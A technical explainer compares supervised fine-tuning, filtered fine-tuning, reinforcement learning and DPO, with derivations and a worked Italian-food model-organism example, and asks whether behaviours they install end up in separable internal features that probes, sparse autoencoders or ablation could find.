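# How fine-tuning method affects whether learned behaviours are stored in separable internal features

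## Fine-tuning methods, internal features and what "separable" means

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that already writes fluently, usually on far fewer examples than before, to change how it responds. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions or to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers also use fine-tuning to plant a behaviour, so that they can search inside the model for something they already know is there. A model deliberately given a known oddity in this way is called a model organism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models of about a billion parameters to favour Italian dishes whenever food came up and to behave normally the rest of the time.

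Fine-tuning may have given the Italian-food model a new internal feature that activates when the topic is food and makes the model favour Italian dishes. But the original model presumably already represented both food and Italian cooking, so fine-tuning may instead have only strengthened the link between them. Anyone who found a new feature could turn it off and recover more or less the original model. If fine-tuning only strengthened a link, the behaviour relies on parts of the model that have other uses, and removing them would also remove some of its competence in cooking. Whether the choice of fine-tuning method affects which of these happens depends on how the methods work.

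### Four ways to install a behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes in prompts paired with responses to imitate, which may come from people or from another model. For each pair the training procedure works out how probable the current model makes the given response, then adjusts the weights (the model's learned numbers) to raise that probability. In the notation of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, training minimises the loss

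$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ its response, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability of that response under a model with weights $\theta$. Models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the loss adds up token by token. Take the response "Try a mushroom risotto", and suppose the model gives "risotto" a probability of 0.02 at the point where it occurs. That token contributes −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Once training has pushed the probability up to 0.5, it contributes 0.7. No term in the loss marks any response as bad. Stir-fry loses ground only because the probabilities of all continuations have to sum to one.

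Filtered SFT, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeps this loss but changes where the responses come from. The developer picks prompts, has the starting model write several responses to each (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations), scores them with a reward model, a separate network trained to rate responses, and runs SFT on the highest-scoring ones (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The selection rule affects which prompts the model trains on. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four responses to each, keeping the best response per prompt gives every prompt one training example. Keeping the best five overall gives one prompt two examples and another none. Some implementations also mix in responses from other models, so a claim about filtered SFT needs to specify which model wrote the responses.

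Reinforcement learning (RL) takes in prompts and a reward function, with no responses to imitate. The current model samples a response, the reward function scores it, an update changes the weights, and the altered model samples again. Lambert and Jiang and colleagues both give the objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

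Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The second term penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, normally the one training began with. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each sampled response, the procedure computes the weight change that would make the response more probable and multiplies it by the reward. Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), first compare the reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, so that a response scoring below its group's average becomes less probable.

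Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected (for example, risotto over stir-fry). It needs no reward model and does not sample new responses during training. Each update widens the gap between the probabilities of the two responses, but the preferred one need not become more likely. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, and the rejected response's falls further. Like the other methods, DPO changes the model's weights but not its architecture. Szablewski and colleagues trained their Italian-food models with SFT and DPO, not RL, so those models can help compare SFT with DPO, but not either method with RL.

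### Activations, features and the instruments that read them

A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, an activation vector, and every layer revises it. The running vector that all the layers read from and add to is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer $\ell$ as a sum, which in shortened notation is

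$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The starting vector $h_0$ encodes the input token. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention, which mostly moves information between positions in the text, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of its feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a fixed "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what any one of them put into the stream and can also remove something from it.

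A single number in the vector, or "neuron", often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, so looking for an Italian-food switch in one neuron often fails. Researchers look for directions instead. Here, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents some property of the input or the upcoming output. Its strength at any moment is the length of the activation's component along that direction. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour, which the looser definition used here leaves open to test. They allow for curved structures as well as straight directions, and caution that a direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be all of how the model represents refusal.

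*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) builds on a further hypothesis, superposition, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more if they are allowed to overlap slightly. Two directions drawn at random in that space typically have a cosine of around 0.02 (one over the square root of 2,000). This overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once, but it makes features less separable. Reading one feature also picks up faint traces of others, and deleting one slightly disturbs those it overlaps with, even if the deleted feature really does control the behaviour in question.

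A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and predicts from it whether some property holds. It learns from labelled examples, so the researcher has to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. This small network learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

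where $b$ is a constant vector and a penalty keeps nearly all the strengths $f_i$ at zero. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the company Anthropic. On an average token fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% therefore lay outside the dictionary, and so might the basis of any given behaviour.

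Steering and ablation both intervene on the model's activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, to see whether a behaviour appears. Ablation removes a direction by replacing the activation $h$ with $h-(h\cdot v)v$, where $v$ is the direction scaled to length one.

Others translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer, as though no layers remained, and lists the tokens that score highest. It gives mostly unreadable results in early layers, which encode things differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this by first multiplying the activation by

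$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer at the same and later positions, taken over a thousand prompts. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the example of feeding in activations from a film review and asking whether the sentiment is positive.

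An oracle's omissions and its correct answers both need careful interpretation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, so a failure to mention Italian food would not prove that the activation doesn't represent it. A correct answer may also depend less on the activation's hidden content than it seems to, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this confound.

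### Four tests of separability

"Separable" can mean passing any one of four tests, and a behaviour can pass some of them and fail others.

The reading test asks whether a linear probe can predict the behaviour from activations alone. It is the easiest to pass.

A tuned model passes the attribution test if a dictionary of features contains one that is present in that model but was absent before fine-tuning. An ordinary SAE describes a single model, so the usual tool is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once with a shared dictionary. A pass would favour the view that fine-tuning added a new switch over the view that it strengthened a link, but it would not show that the feature affects behaviour. Templeton and colleagues look for separate evidence that a feature is active where its concept is present and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn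 that many features extracted by SAEs may be non-causal or illusory.

The removal test checks whether ablating a direction takes away this behaviour, or adding it produces the behaviour, with little effect on anything else. Adding a direction shows that it is enough to produce Italian recommendations, but the tuned model may normally produce them another way. Ablating the direction shows whether the model depends on it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) judges interventions by completeness (how thoroughly they remove the target) and selectivity (how well they preserve everything else). A more powerful intervention may remove more of the target but also damage more of everything else, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, and enough damage makes it impossible to tell why the behaviour changed. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a successful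 case, in which researchers used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations. The model improved on sentences designed to test agreement, and its general performance barely changed.

The weight test sets activations aside. It subtracts the old weights from the new and asks whether the difference is confined to a few directions, or in matrix terms whether it has low rank. Here the training set-up can decide the result in advance. Many fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 2,000 by 2,000, a correction of rank 8 takes 32,000 numbers where a full one would take 4 million. Such a change is confined by construction, whatever the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use a correction of this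 sort as a dial:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{start}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

Setting $q=0$ recovers the starting model, and setting $q=1$ applies the full effect of training. But $q$ scales everything that training changed, including side effects. This shows that one can undo the training, but not that the behaviour is separable from the other changes.

The reading test and the removal test are the easiest pair to confuse, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the tuned model has a coordinate $t$ that equals 1 on food prompts and 0 on all others. Later layers add $3t$ to the scores of Italian dishes and $3t$ to the scores of cooking words in general. The model recommends Italian food exactly when $t=1$, so a probe on $t$ predicts the behaviour perfectly. But setting $t$ to zero removes both the Italian preference and much of the model's ability to talk about cooking, so the behaviour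 can be read from $t$ but can't be removed separately by deleting it. If the original model already represented the topic of food in the same coordinate, the same probe would have worked just as well on its activations, before any training on Italian dishes.

The opposite failure would occur if the model had a coordinate $u$ that also equals 1 on food prompts but that no later layer reads. A probe on $u$ would score 100%, but setting $u$ to zero would change nothing. The behaviour would pass the reading, attribution and removal tests together only if training had added another coordinate that was active on food prompts and used only to compute the scores of Italian dishes.

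Studies of real networks have found the same gap. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes work that deleted information about linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and then measured its performance. Deleting a property that probes detected accurately did not always have a large effect. A probe may even score well on a property that the model does not encode, because the probe can learn it from surface patterns itself. Careful researchers therefore also train the probe on a meaningless control task and compare the results. Amnesic probing, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* also covers, tests causation directly by projecting out everything in the activations that linearly predicts a property and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text.

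### Triggered and general behaviours

Szablewski and colleagues describe each of their planted behaviours as a trigger (a food context) plus a reaction (an Italian dish). To respond differently when the trigger is present, the model has to compute somewhere between input and output whether it is there, which gives a probe something to detect. The model may well have had this computation before fine-tuning, since any competent model can already tell food from other topics. With a nonsense string as the trigger, training would probably have less existing computation to reuse. Research on backdoors, meaning behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the input, often uses artificial triggers of this kind.

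A general behaviour, such as a warmer tone in every reply, does not require this. In principle, adding a single constant vector to the residual stream at every position could produce it. The behaviour might then be easy to remove by subtracting the vector. An ordinary probe is harder to train, because the tuned model supplies no examples without the behaviour and the researcher has to use activations from the starting model for contrast.

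A high rate of the target behaviour on trigger prompts does not show that the model has learned a conditional behaviour, as Wang and colleagues point out, because it may have learned to produce the behaviour unconditionally. They therefore also measure the rate on prompts without the trigger. For one of their medical models, which leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, the two sets of case descriptions differ only in whether the patient is a woman. Szablewski and colleagues ran a comparable check on unrelated prompts. Across their trained models, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of responses on average and 1.0% at most, compared with 0.02% for models without the training. Models that were only instructed in the prompt to show the behaviour did so far more often on unrelated prompts, in up to 12.5% of responses.

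On that evidence, the Italian preference appears almost only on prompts about food. But the check measures only the planted behaviour, and training can also change other aspects of the model's responses to every prompt. Wang and colleagues show two models that express the same planted false beliefs about baking cakes at the same rate, 71%. On ordinary questions, one responds normally and the other repeats itself. An instrument applied to the second model could detect this general damage, which a researcher could mistake for a trace of the planted behaviour.

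## The training data that filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce

Suppose a model, asked what to cook tonight, suggests risotto with probability 0.5, gnocchi with probability 0.1 and a stir-fry with probability 0.4. A developer who wants to train the model to prefer Italian food gives both Italian dishes a reward of 1 and the stir-fry a reward of 0. Filtered SFT and RL can start from the same model and the same reward, and a little algebra shows that their effects on the three probabilities are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

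### The distribution that filtered SFT imitates

Call the starting model $\pi_0$ and suppose the filter keeps a response only if its reward is 1. By Bayes' rule, the accepted responses to a prompt $x$ follow the distribution

$$\pi_+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where $p(x)$ is the starting model's success rate. The stir-fry drops to zero and the other two probabilities get divided by 0.6, which makes them 0.833 and 0.167. Risotto was five times as likely as gnocchi before filtering and still is.

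SFT on these responses minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_+}[\log\pi_\theta]$. That differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_+\|\pi_\theta)$ only by a term without $\theta$ in it, so the loss is lowest where the model reproduces $\pi_+$, provided the network can represent it and the sample is large enough. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the same result token by token. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ a possible next token, then

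$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the starting model's chance of eventually succeeding from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance after it writes $a$. A token that raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9 becomes 1.5 times as probable. A token that doesn't change the chance keeps its old probability, so a model that opens every recommendation with "Try a" will keep doing so.

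Russo also proves that the relative gain in success at each step equals the size of the change, if one measures change by the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(\pi_+\|\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2$$

In the dinner example, success rises from 0.6 to 1, a relative gain of 0.667, and the divergence is also 0.667. Filtering has little effect when the options succeed at nearly the same rate. In Russo's example, the starting model picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After one round of filtering, it picks the worse option 49.5% of the time and the better one 50.5%, which closes 1% of the gap to always picking the better one.

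Filtering is the exact solution to the problem of maximising the first-order improvement in success within a fixed limit on chi-squared change. This measure heavily penalises making rare responses more common. Raising a response's probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 to the chi-squared change, while raising it from 0.1% to 10.1% adds 10. Russo therefore describes the method as cautious.

### The optimum of KL-regularised RL

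In the RL objective from the previous section, take the reference model to be $\pi_0$. To find the best distribution, define

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the divergence between any candidate $\pi$ and $\pi_*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_*)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\Big)+\log Z(x)$$

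The bracketed expression is the RL objective and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so maximising the objective means minimising the divergence from $\pi_*$. This divergence is zero only at $\pi=\pi_*$. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls this optimum the reward-tilted reference.

With a 0/1 reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalising. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the total probability of wrong responses also approaches zero, so $\pi_*$ approaches $\pi_+$.

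| | Risotto | Gnocchi | Stir-fry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| RL optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.669 | 0.134 | 0.197 |
| RL optimum, $\beta=0.2$ | 0.830 | 0.166 | 0.004 |
| Filtered SFT optimum | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |

Every row keeps risotto and gnocchi at 5 to 1, even as the penalty approaches zero. With no penalty ($\beta=0$), any split between the two Italian dishes earns the full reward, so the outcome depends on the path that training takes. Training without a KL penalty is common in practice. Lambert lists several 2026 recipes that omit it, including those for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 and one from his own team.

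### Reaching the same optimum by rejection

A developer can draw samples from $\pi_*$ without running RL at all. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate the classical recipe. Their experiments concern image and molecule generators, but the lemma holds for any model one can sample from. Draw $y$ from the starting model and accept it with probability

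$$\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the reward. The accepted samples then follow $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a constant, and normalising removes the constant. At $\beta=1$ the dinner filter would keep every Italian suggestion and 37% of the stir-fries. About three quarters of all samples would survive, in the proportions of the table's second row. SFT on them has the same optimum as KL-regularised RL.

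The recipe wastes samples when rewards are graded and $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.05$, a response scoring 0.5 below the maximum is kept about once in 22,000 draws. Developers therefore usually keep the best of a fixed number of samples (best-of-N). If rewards vary continuously, a response that outscores a fraction $F$ of the starting model's output is chosen when the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $F^{N-1}$. Best-of-N is thus KL-regularised RL with $(N-1)\log F$ in place of $r/\beta$. (Anil and colleagues describe the factor as $N$, but their formula gives $N-1$.) The weight depends only on a response's rank, so with $N=10$ a response at the 90th percentile always gets 39% of the weight of the very best, and a median response gets 0.2%.

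With a 0/1 reward and ties broken at random, best-of-4 raises the share of Italian suggestions from 60% to 97.4%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.31. On a harder prompt, best-of-4 raises the success rate from 10% to 34%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.64. So a fixed $N$ is equivalent to a penalty that varies with the starting model's success rate on each prompt, whereas an RL run normally applies the same $\beta$ to every prompt.

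### The first update

Training runs rarely reach their optimum, so the direction in which they set out matters as well. On self-generated samples, filtered SFT begins by moving the weights along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_+}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{1}{p}\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

The last step of the derivation uses $\pi_\theta=\pi_0$, which holds at the start of training, and the identity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient algorithm, moves along $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]=\nabla p$. For one prompt, the two methods' expected updates point in the same direction and differ only in length, by a factor of $1/p$.

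Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, extend this to a family of methods with 0/1 rewards. Each method performs gradient ascent on an increasing function of the success rate $p$. The function is $p$ itself for REINFORCE, approximately $\log p$ for rejection sampling, and approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for GRPO. Its slope determines how much weight a prompt receives relative to others.

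| Success rate on the prompt | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The figure of 100 assumes that the developer keeps sampling until a response is correct. With four samples per prompt the weight is 3.9, because most prompts that hard produce no correct response and drop out of the dataset. If the developer pools every accepted response, instead of taking the same number from each prompt, the weighting is equal again, as in REINFORCE, because the number of examples from each prompt is then proportional to its success rate. These details can matter as much as the choice between filtering and RL. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain $p$. They add that none of the algorithms can progress if the base model never produces a correct answer and nobody supplies one.

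GRPO uses failed samples, which filtered SFT discards, but this doesn't change the direction of the expected update. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward, as GRPO does, changes the expected gradient by $c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$. This is $c$ times the gradient of a sum of probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always one. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which only rescales the step.

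A tabular softmax policy, for example, has one adjustable score $\theta_y$ for each response and makes the response's probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. If it samples a stir-fry and the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 0.6, the update changes the stir-fry's score by −0.36, risotto's by +0.30 and gnocchi's by +0.06, all multiplied by the learning rate. Averaged over all three possible samples, the changes are +0.20 for risotto, +0.04 for gnocchi and −0.24 for the stir-fry, the same as REINFORCE gives without the subtraction. The failed samples therefore typically make the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction. This match with REINFORCE requires samples written by the current model, so it does not carry over to DPO's fixed pairs.

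### Fixed and refreshed samples

After the first step the methods diverge, because RL samples again from the altered model and filtered SFT keeps its dataset. For the tabular policy, the expected policy-gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the score of response $y$ by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(r(y)-p)$. For two correct responses $a$ and $b$, the log of their probability ratio therefore changes by

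$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big)$$

This is positive whenever $a$ is the more probable of the two and the model still makes mistakes. Risotto and gnocchi receive the same reward, but the model samples risotto five times as often, so training reinforces it five times as often. The ratio would stay the same only if both scores rose by the same amount.

For very small steps the equations have an exact solution, in which $e^{-\theta_a}-e^{-\theta_b}$ and the sum of the three scores stay constant. The ratio of risotto to gnocchi rises from 5 to about 11 by the time 90% of suggestions are Italian, reaches about 33 at 99%, and keeps rising without limit. Filtered SFT on a fixed dataset also widens the ratio at first, since its first step has the same direction. But its updates to the scores are proportional to $\pi_+(y)-\pi_\theta(y)$, and one in six of its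 examples is still gnocchi. Once the model favours risotto too strongly, the gradient pushes it back, and at full convergence the ratio returns to 5 to 1.

Filtering repeatedly does not reproduce what the policy gradient does. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyse a model that samples, filters and refits exactly, many times. For a single decision, $k$ rounds give probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,r(y)^k$. With rewards of 0 and 1, rounds after the first change nothing, and the correct responses keep their original ratio. With graded rewards, the better response eventually dominates, however rare it was at first. If gnocchi earned 1 and risotto 0.8, gnocchi would overtake after eight rounds. A response with zero starting probability stays at zero, so the procedure converges on the best policy available among responses the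 starting model could already produce.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods between filtered SFT and REINFORCE, with samples refreshed once every $S$ gradient steps. Setting $S=1$ gives REINFORCE, and a large $S$ comes close to repeated filtered SFT. The paper shows that each stage moves the model towards a fixed, reward-weighted copy of its own output, and that the process eventually reaches the optimal choice for any fixed $S$. Refreshing the samples less often can make this faster. When the best of $K$ options starts with a tiny probability $x$, the policy gradient first shifts probability to the more common second-best option, which shrinks both the best option's probability and its gradient. Recovering takes at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps. Refreshing about every $1/x$ steps reduces that to the order of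 $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. With three options and $x=0.001$, and ignoring constants, that is several thousand steps instead of a million. The proofs assume one-shot choices, a separate score for each option and unlimited samples, so the setting is very different from training a language model.

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, by Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), finds a similar loss of rare responses in a toy model of reasoning. Each solution is a path through a tree, and "hard" paths contain at least one improbable step. Without a KL penalty, REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) eventually drive the probability of every hard path towards zero, including paths that are the only correct ones for some problems. Adding a KL penalty or leaving out easy problems helps to preserve them. The theorem also covers a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but this form differentiates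 through the sampling step. That adds a factor that ordinary SFT on a stored dataset does not have, so this part of the result does not apply to filtered SFT as defined here.

In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so the ratio of risotto to gnocchi could drift for other reasons. Still, the algebra is one reason to expect that RL without a penalty will narrow the range of successful responses more than a single round of filtering does, and that this difference will last.

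### Forward and reverse KL

The two methods also minimise KL divergences with the model and target in opposite order. SFT minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which averages over responses in the dataset. KL-regularised RL minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_*)$, which averages over responses from the model in training. Both divergences are zero when the model matches its target exactly, but they rank imperfect models differently.

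The target for both divergences is the filtered distribution, with probability 0.833 for risotto, 0.167 for gnocchi and zero for stir-fries. A model that always recommends risotto has a reverse divergence of 0.18, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never recommends gnocchi. The starting model has a forward divergence of 0.51, but its reverse divergence is infinite because it still recommends stir-fries. A network too limited to match its target will therefore tend to spread its probability over all the responses in the data under SFT, and to concentrate it on some of the good responses under RL.

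In the experiments Lambert cites, models forgot less of their older abilities with RL than with SFT. He says the intuition that SFT should preserve them better assumes a distribution with a single peak, which language models do not have. He also points out that the reverse-KL identity holds only when RL includes a KL penalty, so it does not describe the many RL runs without one.

RL often performs better in practice, which is puzzling if the two objectives can share an optimum. The result is even more puzzling when learning from human preferences. Swamy and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model and then running RL against it has the same optima as fitting the preference data directly, under idealised conditions that include drawing reward models and policies from equivalent classes. Sampling from the model also cannot create information that the preference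 data lacked.

Their experiments nevertheless show a gap. They trained two small Pythia models to summarise posts with the DPO loss, changing only the training pairs. One run used the original preference pairs, and the other used the best and worst of 25 fresh completions, as ranked by a reward model trained on the original pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the fresh pairs raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 49.7% to 56.1% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 54.9% to 60.8% for the larger one.

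Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A modest amount of preference data is enough to learn a fairly simple judge, and RL then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies. They present this as the explanation with the least evidence against it. Their experiments compare offline with online DPO, not filtered SFT with RL. The argument may well extend to filtered SFT, which also uses a judge to select from the model's own output. If so, it would explain why filtered SFT and RL both do better than imitating a fixed dataset, but it would give little reason to expect them to differ from each other.

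### Whose samples pass the filter

So far the starting model has written every sample. When a stronger teacher model writes them instead, the algebra changes. Filtering a teacher's responses yields the teacher's distribution conditioned on acceptance, which may look nothing like $\pi_+$. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, give the exact cost. For any distribution $\pi$ that contains only acceptable responses,

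$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=-\log p+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_+)$$

The first term is the smallest divergence from the starting model that any always-correct distribution can have. The second is zero only for $\pi_+$, so filtering the model's own samples gives the acceptable distribution closest to the starting model. In the dinner example, the minimum divergence is 0.51. A teacher that recommends gnocchi 90% of the time and risotto 10% has a divergence of 1.82, although its suggestions pass the filter just as reliably. On another prompt, a teacher that always gives a response to which the starting model assigns a probability of 0.0001 has a divergence of 9.2. Filtering for correctness leaves the teacher's vocabulary, response length and habits of reasoning in the data.

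The same difference appears in the gradient at a single token. If the model's final score (logit) for token $v$ is $z_v$, then

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(v)}{\partial z_v}=1-\pi(v),\qquad \frac{\partial\log\pi(v)}{\partial z_u}=-\pi(u)\ \text{ for } u\neq v$$

An improbable token therefore gets a larger push. The push on "risotto" is 0.98 when its probability is 0.02, and falls to 0.5 when its probability reaches one half. But a model rarely samples improbable tokens. Averaged over its unfiltered samples, the pushes cancel exactly, so SFT on them would change nothing in expectation. With filtering, Russo's formula implies an average push of $\pi_0(v\mid s)\,(Q/V-1)$. If the chance of success is 0.6 ($V = 0.6$) and writing "risotto" makes success certain ($Q = 1$), the average push on "risotto" is 0.013. It is 0.98 if the training data instead come from a teacher that always writes "risotto"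 at that point.

Self-generated data can produce pushes as large as a teacher's when success is rare. If the model succeeds only by writing a token with probability 0.02, that token appears at that position in every accepted sample, and its average push is 0.98. The plain policy gradient would multiply this by the success rate, giving about 0.02. The filter changes where the pushes fall. On self-generated data, they fall on tokens that affect success and average out elsewhere. A teacher's data can push at every token where the teacher writes differently from the student, even if the difference doesn't matter to the task.

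Karan and colleagues tried to remove this excess while keeping the content of expert data. Their procedure starts from an expert's solution and repeatedly cuts the current version at a random point, then has the base model write a new continuation with the expert solution in its prompt. A Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that cannot be sampled directly, accepts or rejects each result. The rule favours versions to which the base model assigns high probability without the expert solution in its prompt. In theory, no step can move the data further from the base model. In their measurements, the divergence fell as the number of steps rose from 0 to 10, while accuracy after fine-tuning tended to rise.

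On hard mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B started at 31.5% accuracy. SFT on the original expert solutions lowered this to 24.3%, GRPO raised it to 45.7%, and SFT on the resampled solutions raised it to 49.5%. In chemistry, a larger Qwen model started at 34.3% and reached 61.8% with ordinary SFT and 66.0% with SFT on resampled data. On medical questions, the fine-tuned models all scored within two percentage points of one another. The mathematics comparison between SFT and RL is imperfect because plain GRPO never saw the expert solutions, but a variant that did see them reached 47.0%. Training with the same SFT loss produced a model worse than the starting model on one version of the data and better than RL on another, which suggests that much of what people attribute to SFT as a method comes from the training data.

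A dataset is also on-policy only for a particular model. Qwen did worse with data resampled for Olmo, a model from another family, than with any of the baselines. Even a prompted copy of the same model samples from a different distribution. In the chemistry test, training on expert solutions that the base model had rewritten in its own words gave 61.3%, no better than training on the originals.

### Two predictions about features

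All of these results concern probabilities of outputs. None of the works above looked inside a model for features, so what follows is inference.

Training on a teacher's data should push a model towards new, distinctive features. The data contains tokens at many positions that are improbable under the starting model, often in a consistent style that the model seldom produces. A direction that is active throughout the text and makes all those tokens more likely would lower the loss quickly. This inference is weakest where the model already represents the teacher's style. For example, a model that has a feature for how an Italian cook writes could strengthen that feature instead of forming a new one.

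Self-generated data should mostly reweight features that already exist, whether a filter selects it or RL uses it directly. The starting model, or a slightly altered version of it, produced every response in the data using computations it already had, and training changes how often each response occurs. This should hold less well when the behaviour is so rare at first that the training updates become as large as those from a teacher's data, or when many rounds of fresh sampling add up to a large change in the model. Karan and colleagues found that after SFT on data moved close to Olmo's own distribution, the model solved some chemistry problems in up to 67% of attempts, though it had never solved them before, even with many tries. That data carried information from an expert, but the result shows that staying close to a model's own distribution does not rule out new abilities.

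On this reasoning, the source of the samples should matter more for separability than the choice between SFT and RL. A direct test would be to train the same behaviour to the same strength in three copies of a model, the first with filtered SFT on the model's own samples, the second with RL, and the third with filtered SFT on a teacher's samples. The reasoning would be wrong if the new features in the first two copies differed from each other as much as either set differed from those in the third.

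## How far each method moves the model's outputs and weights

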